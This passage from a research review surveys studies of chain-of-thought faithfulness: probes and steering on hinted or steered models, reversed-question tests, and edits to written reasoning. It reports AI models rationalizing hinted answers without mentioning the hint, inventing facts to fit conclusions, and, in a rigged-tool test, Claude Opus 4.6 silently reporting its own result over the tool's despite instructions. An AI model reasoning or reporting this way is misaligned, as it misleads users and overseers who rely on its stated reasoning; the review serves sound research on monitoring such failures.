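For comparison, GPT-5-nano read the hinted prompt, the full reasoning, the answer and a description of the hint, then judged whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. In distinguishing motivated answers from aligned ones, probes that used activations from before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the whole text. Probes at the end of the reasoning did better, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. In one ARC-Challenge question, Qwen switched from A to B after a metadata hint and argued for B without mentioning the hint. GPT-5-nano judged the answer unmotivated, while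 the probe gave it a score of 0.954.

The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same model, question set and hint type, while GPT-5-nano, a small model, had only instructions. The result shows that the activations contain information that GPT-5-nano did not get from the text. Showing that the text lacks this information would require at least testing a classifier trained on the text with the same labels.

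Duszenko's *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) compared probes with text classifiers on sentences that commit a reasoning model to agreeing with its user. In two Qwen models, the two methods did equally well when the test included weak commitments. On the strongest commitments, the probes did better by 5.1 percentage points in the larger model and 3.1 in the smaller. In a Falcon model, the signal may have been mostly in the wording.

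A warning given before the model has written anything is useful only if it also distinguishes motivated cases from resistant ones. Mirtaheri and Belkin report scores between 0.65 and 0.82 for their probes on this harder task, across models, question sets and hint types. They suggest saving tokens by using such a probe to stop a run before the model writes a rationalization.

They don't report testing a probe on a type of hint it wasn't trained on, and an auditor would rarely know the type in advance. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) gives some related evidence, although its probes predicted whether a model would acknowledge a cue, not whether it had followed one. On GPQA, probes for a single cue scored 0.61 to 0.70, and probes trained on several cues scored about 0.6 or less. Steering generalized much better.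 In Gemma-3 12B, a vector built from one cue raised acknowledgement of other cues about as much as vectors built for those cues. On MMLU, steering reduced the share of cue-following answers that didn't acknowledge the cue from 31% to 5%, while the model chose the cued option about as often as before. So steering with a single direction can have a similar effect across cues even where probes predict acknowledgement poorly.

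### The U-shaped curve

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover which option the prompt had hinted at. At the end of the reasoning, these probes were right more than 86% of the time in every setting for Qwen and Gemma. They were less accurate for Llama, but still well above chance.

For Qwen on MMLU with the sycophancy hint, the accuracy at layer 20 was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell towards the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and rose to 95% at the end. They interpret this as evidence that the model re-engages with the hint as it approaches its answer, even when the reasoning never mentions the hint.

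The curve is consistent with a model that reads the hint, works on the question, and then returns to the hint to choose an answer. But the model could still be using the hint at the low point in the middle, because attention can retrieve it from the prompt without every token in between carrying a copy. The hint may also have changed the reasoning by then, since Macar and colleagues found that its influence usually builds up gradually.

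The rise at the end is also not specific to motivated answers. End-of-reasoning probes recovered the hinted option well even when the model had rejected it. A model that compares its own result with the expert's before disagreeing has to use the hint at that point just as much as one that adopts the expert's answer. In work on response planning without hints, Dong and colleagues found a similar dip and recovery when they probed for features of the finished response. The pattern may therefore reflect how models store information while they write.

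Blocking the model's attention to the hint could test the re-engagement account. If the model attends to the hint again only at the end, blocking attention at that point should restore its own answer, while blocking it in the middle should change little. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not run an intervention, and they leave open whether the features their probes rely on cause motivated reasoning.

### What else the probe could be detecting

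Because the text contains no rationalization before the reasoning starts, a probe applied then can only detect conditions that make rationalization likely, such as the model's uncertainty about the question or a conflict between the hint and the answer it would otherwise give. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning could still be relying on those conditions.

An invented example shows how well a probe could score using only such shortcuts. A model answers 100 questions with four options each, and an experimenter then hints at each option in turn. The model is sure of 50 answers, all of them correct, and ignores every hint against them. It is unsure of the other 50, gets 30 of them right, and follows every hint. This gives 100 aligned, 150 motivated and 150 resistant answers. The table gives the AUC of a probe that detects one fact perfectly and nothing else.

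| What the probe detects | Motivated versus aligned | Motivated versus all others |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unsure about the question | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| The hint conflicts with the model's own answer | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| The hinted option is wrong | 0.83 | 0.59 |

A real probe would detect these facts imperfectly and could combine them. Even so, a probe could score between 0.65 and 0.82 without learning anything about how the model justifies its answers.

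Models give in to users more often when they are unsure. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty by sampling answers to each question up to 100 times, then had a user suggest a different, wrong option. On economics questions, their seven models switched 10% of the time on average when all the samples had agreed, and 38% when they had not. For medical diagnoses, the figures were 29% and 40%. Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, since the models sometimes switched even when all their samples had agreed. A white-box analysis in *BrokenMath* (2025), a benchmark for sycophancy in theorem proving, also linked sycophancy to uncertainty, finding higher average confidence in solutions that did not go along with the user.

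Confidence also affects the labels themselves. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, sampled three small reasoning models hundreds of times per question, with and without a hint attributed to a professor, a friend or a dog. If $p$ is the chance that a model picks an option without the hint and $p'$ is the chance with it, then

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \Delta$$

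and the average shift $\Delta$ was roughly the same for any $p$ between 10% and 90%. With a shift of 2, an option that the model picked 10% of the time rises to 45%, and one that it picked 40% of the time rises to 83%. The same push therefore produces a switch much more often when the model was already close to choosing the hinted option. Mirtaheri and Belkin labelled each case from one run with the hint and one without, which turns this continuous influence into a yes or no.

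The models weighed the evidence poorly, though yielding to a hint when unsure might seem reasonable. In two of the three, hints made the suggested answer more likely even when the models were told in the prompt that the source of the hints was never right.

A conflict between the hint and the model's own answer is harder to separate from motivated reasoning, because by definition motivated answers always involve such a conflict and aligned answers never do. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, gave Llama3-8B passages that contradicted facts it had memorized. Just before the model answered, a probe of its activations detected the conflict with about 90% accuracy, most clearly around the 14th layer. Another probe predicted whether the model would follow the passage or its memory, most accurately at about the 16th layer.

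A probe that detects such a conflict is still useful to an auditor. If the model ends on the hinted option and the probe shows that it would have chosen another without the hint, the hint probably changed the answer. This is evidence about the answer's origin, but it doesn't show whether the premises are false or whether the text misrepresents how the model reached its answer, since a model that gave sensible weight to an expert's opinion would have had the same conflict.

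The third shortcut is the model's estimate of which option is right. Most hints that contradict a capable model's first answer point to a wrong option, so motivated answers are mostly wrong and aligned ones mostly right. According to *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs*, a model's activations contain an estimate of whether each option is correct. A probe applied before the reasoning could distinguish motivated from aligned answers well by reading that estimate for the hinted option.

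### Controls for confidence and difficulty

The most direct control for confidence is to sample each question many times without a hint and compare only cases in which the hinted option started with the same probability. The probe should then predict the size of the shift $\Delta$, because at equal starting probabilities the difference between one motivated and one aligned answer may be luck. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues found that hints shifted some question-and-option pairs much more than others. The pairs that shifted most when the hint came from a friend also tended to shift most when it came from a dog, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89, so such a probe would have a consistent pattern to predict. However, they studied only answers, and nobody has reported training a probe on this shift.

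Comparing motivated cases only with resistant ones would rule out a probe that merely detects conflict, since both involve a conflict. Mirtaheri and Belkin's broader task mixes resistant with aligned cases. Their data would also allow comparisons within a single question, because they hinted at every option. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses such a design to study reasoning errors. The two contexts in each pair contain the same problem and differ only in one planted wrong answer, so a probe can't separate them by the problem's difficulty.

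Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, have come closest to running the missing controls. They took maths problems that Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen-2.5-7B had got wrong and added a user's correct guess to the prompt. They kept the cases in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the guess, and compared them with problems it had solved unaided. All the answers in both groups were correct, so a probe could not succeed by detecting wrong answers. They ran the probes on the finished reasoning, with the guess removed from the prompt.

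| What the classifier used | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations after the full reasoning | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Activations from the question alone | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| The text of the reasoning | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The question and the wording account for much of the probes' performance, but the probes still beat the better of the two baselines by about 0.1 in each model. Confidence could explain some of that lead, because the model had failed the problems in one group and solved those in the other. The labels are also noisy. The models solved 59% of the failed problems when Angdembay and colleagues let them try again without a hint, so many of the answers attributed to the hint may have been lucky second attempts.

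Their best evidence that the probes found something more comes from reasoning that human annotators labelled faithful or unfaithful. On wrong answers, Llama's hint probe separated the two with an average AUC of 0.62 across layers. A question-only probe trained on the same hint labels scored 0.41 and the text classifier 0.48, both no better than chance. But the effect is small and fragile. Qwen's probe transferred when trained on logic questions but not on maths problems, while Llama's did the reverse. The probe also transferred only to wrong answers, which is odd because the hinted answers were all correct. Angdembay and colleagues don't know what the two sets have in common.

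How researchers produce their examples also matters. In the same study, seven models received the correct answer and an instruction to justify it. Probes could tell this reasoning from genuine solutions in every model, but in the two models with human labels, they did not transfer to either the right answers or the wrong ones. This is a reason for caution about Mirtaheri and Belkin's consistency hints, which ask the model to explain an answer presented as its own. A probe trained on them may have learned to recognise that request.

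### Translating activations into text

A probe finds only the property that its labels define. Natural Language Autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, need no such labels and produce a description in ordinary English. Each consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation $h$ in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and produces an activation $\hat{h}$. Training reduces

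$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

so the verbalizer does well when its description contains what the reconstructor needs. Both models first practise on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which keeps the descriptions readable. After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break after "grab it", the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. To test whether the representation behind this description affected the poem, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model at the line break with the difference between the two outputs. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house"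 became the most common endings.

The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were incoherent, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited version had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.6 may hold the plan at another layer or spread it over several tokens. They also note that a vector made from text about a mouse might simply promote the word "mouse" wherever it is added.

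The descriptions are weaker evidence than the steering. They often contain false statements about the prompt, and in this case they referred to an introductory line that did not exist. Broad themes are more reliable than details, as are claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not contain. If the activation encoded only that a funny couplet mentions a carrot and has just reached "grab it", the verbalizer could still infer "rabbit". Opus 4.6 may also have been trained on the published couplet, since it wrote the same second line as Haiku.

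In another case, from a test before the release of Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that stored answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it noticed the mismatch at that point and had not planned to mislead.

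They checked this account with an attribution graph. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, well before the tool returned anything. The model's final answer drew on both the tool's result and its own earlier one, but more strongly on its own. The answer it had committed to beforehand came from the question and was correct. The problem was that the user had asked for the tool's result and received the model's own, without any indication in the reply.

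## Testing whether an early answer distorts the stated facts

In the rigged tool test, Claude Opus 4.6 had settled early on 491, which was correct. Committing early to a correct answer needn't distort anything, because sound reasoning leads to that answer anyway. But to reach a wrong answer, a model has to state something false, draw a conclusion that its premises don't support, or leave out the fact that would have settled the question.

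In a poem, the model can fit a line to a rhyme chosen in advance without saying anything false. When steering changes the rhyme from "trick" to "rain", the model swaps one image for another. Testing for distorted facts can therefore catch some rationalizations that would count as planning if we tested only for an early endpoint.

An experimenter can test this by changing the endpoint, for example by steering the model or reversing the question, and checking whether the stated facts change too. The experimenter should also repeat each prompt, because a model that can't reliably recall a date may give different dates even when the endpoint stays the same. A second control is to ask for the fact by itself, which gives a baseline answer when no conclusion depends on it.

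### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso changed the endpoint by steering. They used five small models: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. All had been trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The models answered yes-or-no questions from four tasks:

- *Anachronisms*: does a sentence contain something from the wrong period, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima?
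- *Logical deduction*: does a statement fit a described order, such as that of three books on a shelf?
- *Social chemistry*: is an action, such as "telling on people", appropriate?
- *Sports understanding*: is a sentence about an athlete plausible?

They recorded the residual stream at the last token before the reasoning began and sorted the recordings by the model's eventual answer. The probe is the difference between the two averages,

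$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{yes}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no}}$$

and its score for a new question with activation $h$ is $w^{\top}h$. A higher score means that the model is more likely to answer yes.

On most tasks the probes predicted the model's answer with an AUC above 0.9. The answer was hardest to predict on logical deduction, where the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88, depending on the model. Written reasoning also improves accuracy most on that task.

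At most, a high score shows that the model committed to its answer early, which isn't necessarily a fault. To find out whether the early signal could affect the answer and the reasoning, Cox and colleagues had to change the signal.

### Steering towards a wrong answer

They took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered it towards the other answer by adding $\alpha w$ to its activations. A large enough disturbance in any direction could change an answer, so they also steered with vectors of the same length at right angles to $w$. In most combinations of model and task, steering along $w$ changed the answer much more often than steering with these vectors.

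They then examined the reasoning behind the wrong answers. Suppose the question is whether "Lionel Messi shot a free throw" is plausible. Messi plays soccer and free throws belong to basketball, so the expected answer is no. A model steered towards yes could justify it in several ways:

| Category | Stated premises | Are the premises true? | Does "plausible" follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Messi is a basketball player. Free throws are part of basketball. | No | Yes |
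| Non-entailment | Messi is a soccer player. Free throws are part of basketball. | Yes | No |
| Hallucination | Messi is a tennis player. Free throws are part of basketball. | No | No |

A reader who checks only the logic will miss confabulation, as in the cosine problem. The same reader should notice non-entailment, where the facts are stated correctly but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

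GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified the responses. It received the question, the correct answer, the tested model's answer and the full response, and judged whether any premise was false and whether the conclusion followed. To check its consistency, Cox and colleagues had it judge a random sample of 200 responses again. The first time, it had labelled 108 as hallucination, 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. It had labelled the other five as sound, which was a mistake because every answer was wrong.

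The second round gave the same label in 81.5% of cases. The two verdicts agreed 92% of the time on whether a premise was false and 89.5% of the time on whether the conclusion followed. The judge was therefore fairly consistent, but this doesn't show that its labels were correct. In one response, a Qwen model described telling on people as "whistleblowing" and therefore commendable. The judge labelled this confabulation because, in its view, "telling on people" usually refers to tattling about minor matters. Another reader might call the model's reading a generous interpretation.

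Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation is a sign of intact reasoning, because the model has to choose falsehoods that fit the conclusion. Some examples look like this. In one, a steered model was told that Mel had finished above Ada in a golf tournament, but it wrote that Ada had therefore finished above Mel and concluded that Ada could have come first.

The hallucinations weaken this argument. In the sample of 200, 155 responses contained a false premise, but the conclusion followed in only 47 of those (30%). If the models were producing false premises to support the answer, the conclusion should have followed far more often. Some responses had broken down, including one that used the made-up word "choyevness". An earlier experiment with Gemma 2 9B, on sports questions alone, split more cleanly, with GPT-4 classing 34 of 69 responses as non-entailment and 31 as confabulation. The balance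 between the failures therefore depends on the model, the task and the strength of steering, and none of these figures is an estimate of how often unsteered models confabulate.

### Whether the steering changed an early belief

Cox and colleagues steered at every token after the prompt, including the final answer. A changed answer may therefore mean only that the steering made the word "yes" or "no" more likely at the end. The non-entailment cases fit this explanation as well as they fit an early belief that bypasses the reasoning. They acknowledge the problem and suggest stopping the steering before the final-answer phrase. They conclude that an answer-related direction exists before the reasoning and can influence the output, but leave open whether steering changes a commitment the model had already made.

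The steering's effect on the last word can't explain confabulation, because the false premise comes earlier. But the steering was also active while the model wrote that premise, so it might have changed the model's representation of Messi's sport. In that case, the model would be reasoning faithfully from a corrupted belief.

The earlier Gemma experiment gives some evidence against random corruption. Steering from "plausible" to "implausible" could work by making the model deny everything, but steering from "implausible" to "plausible" requires premises that match each other. Gemma wrote that a bicycle kick was a common goal in basketball and that "maradona'd" described a skilful move in hockey. The sport changed with the athlete, so the steering did not just put one sport into every answer.

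Even so, the model may not have planned these premises. Cox and colleagues found that the probe directions promoted general terms such as "impossible" and "inappropriate". They suggest that a pre-committed answer may be a concept like implausibility rather than a stored "no". Steering away from implausibility at every token could make the model treat each odd pairing as plausible as it wrote it, without choosing any premise to support the conclusion.

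Steering only at the last token before the reasoning would be a better test of planning. If the model then wrote false premises that supported the new answer, the steering must have led to them. Researchers would still need to check that the steering had not directly altered the model's representation of the facts.

### Weaker evidence in reasoning models

Cox and colleagues repeated the experiments on GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The probes did much worse than on the other models, except on anachronisms, where they still scored above 0.9. Steering had a negligible effect compared with the orthogonal baseline, even on anachronisms. They suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the chain of thought. However, they tested only one such model, and their steering method may not suit it.

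Steering did work on two other reasoning models, where Esakkiraja and colleagues targeted the decision to call a tool. They built their vector in the same way, as a difference between averages taken before the reasoning. At the strongest setting, it reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, its reasoning was that the user might want the song, the available function was for volume, and so the correct action was to set the volume to 100. The model described the tool correctly but drew an absurd conclusion, so checking its premises about the tool would not have revealed the problem.

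These experiments have the same weakness as Cox and colleagues', because the steering continued while the model wrote. That may also explain why Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with its reasoning mode on than off, since a longer text gives the vector more chances to affect the output.

The difficulty of the question matters too. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) probed DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B as they reasoned. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the probes could identify the final answer long before a monitor could tell it from the text. On hard science questions, by contrast, the researchers found genuine reasoning. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large shift, so those passages seem to reflect real changes of answer.

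*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found little sign of an early decision when Qwen3-8B reasoned about whether an assistant should speak or stay silent at a given point in a group conversation. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.66, barely better than the 0.63 of a classifier that used only the text. The probe's score was about the same three quarters of the way through the reasoning and rose to 0.98 at the end. On a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning, the probe scored 0.997 at the start, so the method can detect an early decision when there is one. These figures come from short reconstructed conversations. On full conversations, the probe found a modest early signal.

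Mendi and Bent also tested whether the model's stated reason was present in advance. Each conversation had a gap, such as a missing definition or factual correction, which the model sometimes misidentified in its reasoning. They trained probes on cases where the stated gap matched the actual one, then tested them on cases where the two differed.

| Version of the model | Position | Probe matches the actual gap | Probe matches the stated gap |
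|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Before reasoning | 35% | 26% |
| Original | End of reasoning | 20% | 40% |
| Trained with rewards for correct decisions | Before reasoning | 20% | 51% |
| Trained with rewards for correct decisions | End of reasoning | 14% | 51% |

In the original model, the probe favoured the stated gap only after the model had written its reasoning. The version rewarded both for correct decisions and for depending on its own reasoning showed the same pattern. This suggests that the explanation formed during the reasoning, although the later probe may just be picking up what the model had already written. By contrast, in the version rewarded only for correct decisions, the probe matched the stated gap equally often before and after the reasoning, but the difference between the stated and actual gaps wasn't statistically significant at either position.

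The labels are also unreliable. Two people sorted 120 of the model's explanations using the same categories and agreed on only 38% of them. With that reservation, the original model's results illustrate that a false explanation can come from a mistake in the reasoning, even when there is no earlier answer to justify.

### Asking the question in reverse

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* tests models without steering or hints. The researchers asked models whether one thing was, for example, larger, later or further north than another, then asked again with the names swapped. Two things can't each be larger than the other, so a model that answers yes both times must be wrong at least once.

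The 2026 version of the paper covers 4,834 pairs of questions about little-known people, places and works. The researchers collected ten responses to each question from 15 production models and one base model. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Across all questions of the same type, such as which book has fewer pages, the model's share of yes answers was at least 5 points away from half.
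3. The question with the lower accuracy was the one where this bias pointed to the wrong answer.

These conditions test for a systematic preference for yes or no that the reasoning never mentions. For the unfaithful pairs, the table also shows how often an automated judge found two patterns, which can occur in the same pair. In the first, the model changed the facts it stated to suit the answer. In the second, it gave the same reasoning both times but failed to reverse its final yes or no.

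| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Facts changed | Answer not reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 51% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 67% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 76% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.84% | 14% | 94% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | 100% | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% | 100% | 0% |

The first pattern is close to confabulation, and the second is close to non-entailment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking mostly failed at the last step, and the few failures of the reasoning models in the table involved changed facts. But the last row is based on only two pairs, and the judge was only moderately reliable at telling the patterns apart.

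An earlier version of the paper reported much higher rates, including the 16.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.0% for ChatGPT-4o cited above. These fell to 1.84% and 0.49% after Arcuschin and colleagues removed more of the ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous. That is higher than the best models' unfaithfulness rates, so ambiguity could account for some of their failures. One published example compares the areas of two cities, and sources disagree about the size of one.

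### Facts that change with the question

In the clearest example, Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the lengths of two novels, *The Great Hunt* and *House of Leaves*. It said *House of Leaves* had about 700 pages whichever book it was asked about. When asked whether *The Great Hunt* was longer, it said that book had more than 800 pages in seven of ten responses, which supported a yes. When asked whether *House of Leaves* was longer, it said *The Great Hunt* had about 600 pages every time, which also supported a yes.

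Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking did something similar with two Indian films. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but placed *Puratchikkaaran* before or after it depending on the question. It answered yes in 25 of 25 responses to one version of the question and 23 of 25 to the other. When asked only for the date of *Puratchikkaaran*, without extended thinking, it said it didn't have the information. With extended thinking, it gave dates from 1987 to 2013. It expressed some uncertainty in about a third of its reasoning on the comparison questions, but in none of its final responses.

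A model can also keep the facts the same but change the standard it uses to compare them. When Gemini 2.5 Flash compared a river in India with a salt flat in Argentina, it used their hemispheres to deny that the river was south of the salt flat, but often denied the reverse by arguing that "south of" meant little for places on different continents. Across the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 18% of those pairs involved a change of argument without a change of facts, which checking each stated fact would miss.

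Arcuschin and colleagues call this implicit post-hoc rationalization, but they haven't established that the answer came first. The wording of the question might affect which fact the model recalls, and that fact might then lead to the answer. For example, the question "Was this film released later?" could make the model more likely to give a late date when it doesn't know the real one.

They offer two arguments for rationalization. The first is that recall can't explain the cases where only the argument changes. The second is that they found traces of the bias in Llama 3.3 70B before the reasoning began. A probe could predict how often the model would say yes to questions about a subject the probe hadn't seen in training. At the best layer and position, it explained 67% of the variation. That is good evidence of an early tendency, but choosing the best of many probes inflates the result,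 and the probe predicts an average for a type of question, not the answer to a particular one. The result also doesn't show that the tendency changes the dates or page counts the model states. To test that, a researcher could steer the model along the probe's direction before the reasoning while keeping the question's wording fixed.

Longer reasoning did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose from 0.04% to 0.25% when its limit was raised from 1,024 to 64,000 thinking tokens. With the lower limit, it sometimes declined to answer for lack of information, but with the higher limit, it could invent reasons for a yes or a no.

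### Invented and missing facts without steering

Models also invent support for false statements they are given. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examines 2,763 responses in which models followed a document containing a false answer, and checks whether the models claimed in their reasoning to know the answer independently. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest rate of such claims, at 15.2%, or about 9% after correction for the judge's errors. When a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, it wrote that there was indeed a village of that name in Nebraska. In one response, Gemini instead concluded in its reasoning that the document was wrong, then gave the document's answer anyway. Confabulation and something close to non-entailment therefore both occur without steering, though the study doesn't show that the models settled on the false answer before they began reasoning.

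A model can also keep an early answer without stating anything false. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The user should drive, because the car has to be there to be washed, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. In one of these, it considered walking speed, the weather and effort, briefly raised the possibility that the car was already near the car wash, and moved on. Its points about walking were reasonable, but it never dealt with the need to get the car there.

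To look for an early commitment, Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Using activations from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 responses (68%), compared with 17% on unrelated text. But it also answered "walk" for five of the six responses that recommended driving. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that longer reasoning occasionally overrides it. The result could equally mean that the oracle detects a leaning rather than a commitment, and the sample is too small to show which explanation is right.

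To catch this mistake, an auditor would have to identify the fact that decides the question and check whether the reasoning uses it. Supplying that fact may not correct the answer. When the instructions said that the car was parked in the user's driveway, the model still recommended walking in at least 85% of sampled responses.

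## Testing whether the written steps affect the answer

Researchers test mediation by altering the written steps and leaving the prompt unchanged, whereas Jo added a fact to the prompt. The results are easy to misread because, as in the Paris example, there can be good reasons for a model's answer to stay the same.

### The edits of 2023

Most of the edits now in use go back to Lanham and colleagues' *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of a people called Huhulians own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model has to say what share of all Huhulians have at least four. It multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2%, which is correct. Lanham and colleagues disturbed reasoning like this in four ways:

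- *Cutting it short.* They deleted everything after a certain sentence and asked for the answer immediately. If the model already answers 7.2%, it did not need the remaining sentences.
- *Inserting a mistake.* A second model rewrote one sentence with an error in it, and the first model continued from there. A changed answer shows that the model used the sentence.
- *Paraphrasing.* A second model reworded the start of the reasoning without seeing the question. If accuracy drops, the original wording may have carried information that a reader would miss.
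- *Filler.* They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. If the dots help as much as the reasoning did, the benefit came from the extra computation and not from what the text said.

The dots did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing hardly changed it. The effect of cutting the reasoning short depended on the questions. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on algebra problems. The model's reliance on its reasoning had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but only the algebra answers depended on the reasoning more.

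These results are dated, since the model's reasoning averaged four sentences and a current reasoning model may write thousands of words. Later researchers have adapted the tests to single answers. For example, Zaman and Srivastava replace a whole chain of thought with a single "..." and count the reasoning as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. An unchanged answer shows only that the model can reach it without the text. The model may still have used the text when it was there.

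Counting only changed answers also misses smaller effects. *LIFT* (2025) scores a step by how far altering it lowers the log-probability of the original answer:

$$\log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r')$$

where $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer, $r$ the original reasoning and $r'$ the altered version. If an alteration lowers the answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.60, the model will usually still give the same answer, but the score is about 0.5 instead of zero.

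### One altered multiplication

Suppose a shop has 17 boxes of 24 pens and gives away 58 pens. A model works out how many are left by writing 17 × 24 = 408 and then 408 − 58 = 350. An experimenter changes 408 to 418 in the first step and has the model continue from there. If the model uses the altered number, it should answer 360, but it answers 350.

The first thing to check is whether the model corrected the step in its text. A correction such as "Wait, 17 × 24 is 408" means the model read the step and openly rejected it. Without one, the unchanged answer has at least three possible explanations, and each needs a further test.

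| Explanation | Further test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model had already settled on 350 and ignored the step | Cut the working off before the multiplication, then separately alter each of the other steps | It answers 350 every time |
| It noticed the error and used 408 without saying so | Find where the activations represent 408 after the written 418, and patch in 428 | It answers 370 |
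| It worked the answer out later by a second route | Make the same patch, and also cut the working off before the multiplication | The patch changes nothing, and the model cut off early does not yet answer 350 |

Even these results would leave some doubt, because a model that has to answer early may do the whole sum at that moment, without having settled on an answer before. A probe that found 350 in the activations before the cut would be better evidence for the first explanation.

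None of the three explanations amounts to rationalization. A model that worked out 350 immediately and then planned an explanation leading to it would keep 350 after the edit. So would a model that took 350 from a user's remark and wrote the multiplication to fit. The unchanged answer is correct in both cases and doesn't show where it came from.

### Open and silent repairs

Researchers have found that models sometimes point out errors in their written steps when correcting them, and sometimes correct them silently. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed numbers in the working of school maths problems that the models had solved. They read the models' continuations themselves because they could not build an accurate enough automated judge. They called a recovery faithful if the model pointed out the error, and unfaithful if it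 reached the right answer without doing so.

GPT-4 recovered most often when it could copy the correct number from earlier in the text, and least often when the same wrong number appeared twice. Its open repairs followed this pattern closely, while its silent ones varied less. All three models that Yee and colleagues tested recovered more often when a number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. With the larger errors, GPT-4 made more open repairs and fewer silent ones, whereas the increase for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B was mainly in silent repairs. Yee and colleagues infer that different mechanisms produce the two kinds of repair. If so, a model's overall recovery rate is a poor guide to whether its written steps show the correction.

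Reasoning models have since become much better at recovering. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open models on 600 maths problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems that all the models had solved. They interrupted each chain of thought at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes. Some changes were harmless, such as a correct step written by another model. Others added noise, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia, or were meant to mislead, such as a wrong step or a made-up mathematical fact. The original model then continued each altered chain eight times, and counted as recovering if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

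Most models recovered almost every time, although early changes did more harm than late ones. When three models were interrupted 30% of the way through, one with 1.5 billion parameters recovered 65.3% of the time, one with 8 billion recovered 94.0% of the time, and QwQ-32B recovered 99.3% of the time. QwQ-32B also recovered 97.1% of the time when continuing the smallest model's chain, while the smallest model recovered 67.1% of the time when continuing QwQ-32B's. Recovery therefore depends mostly on which model continues the chain and much less on the quality of the existing text.

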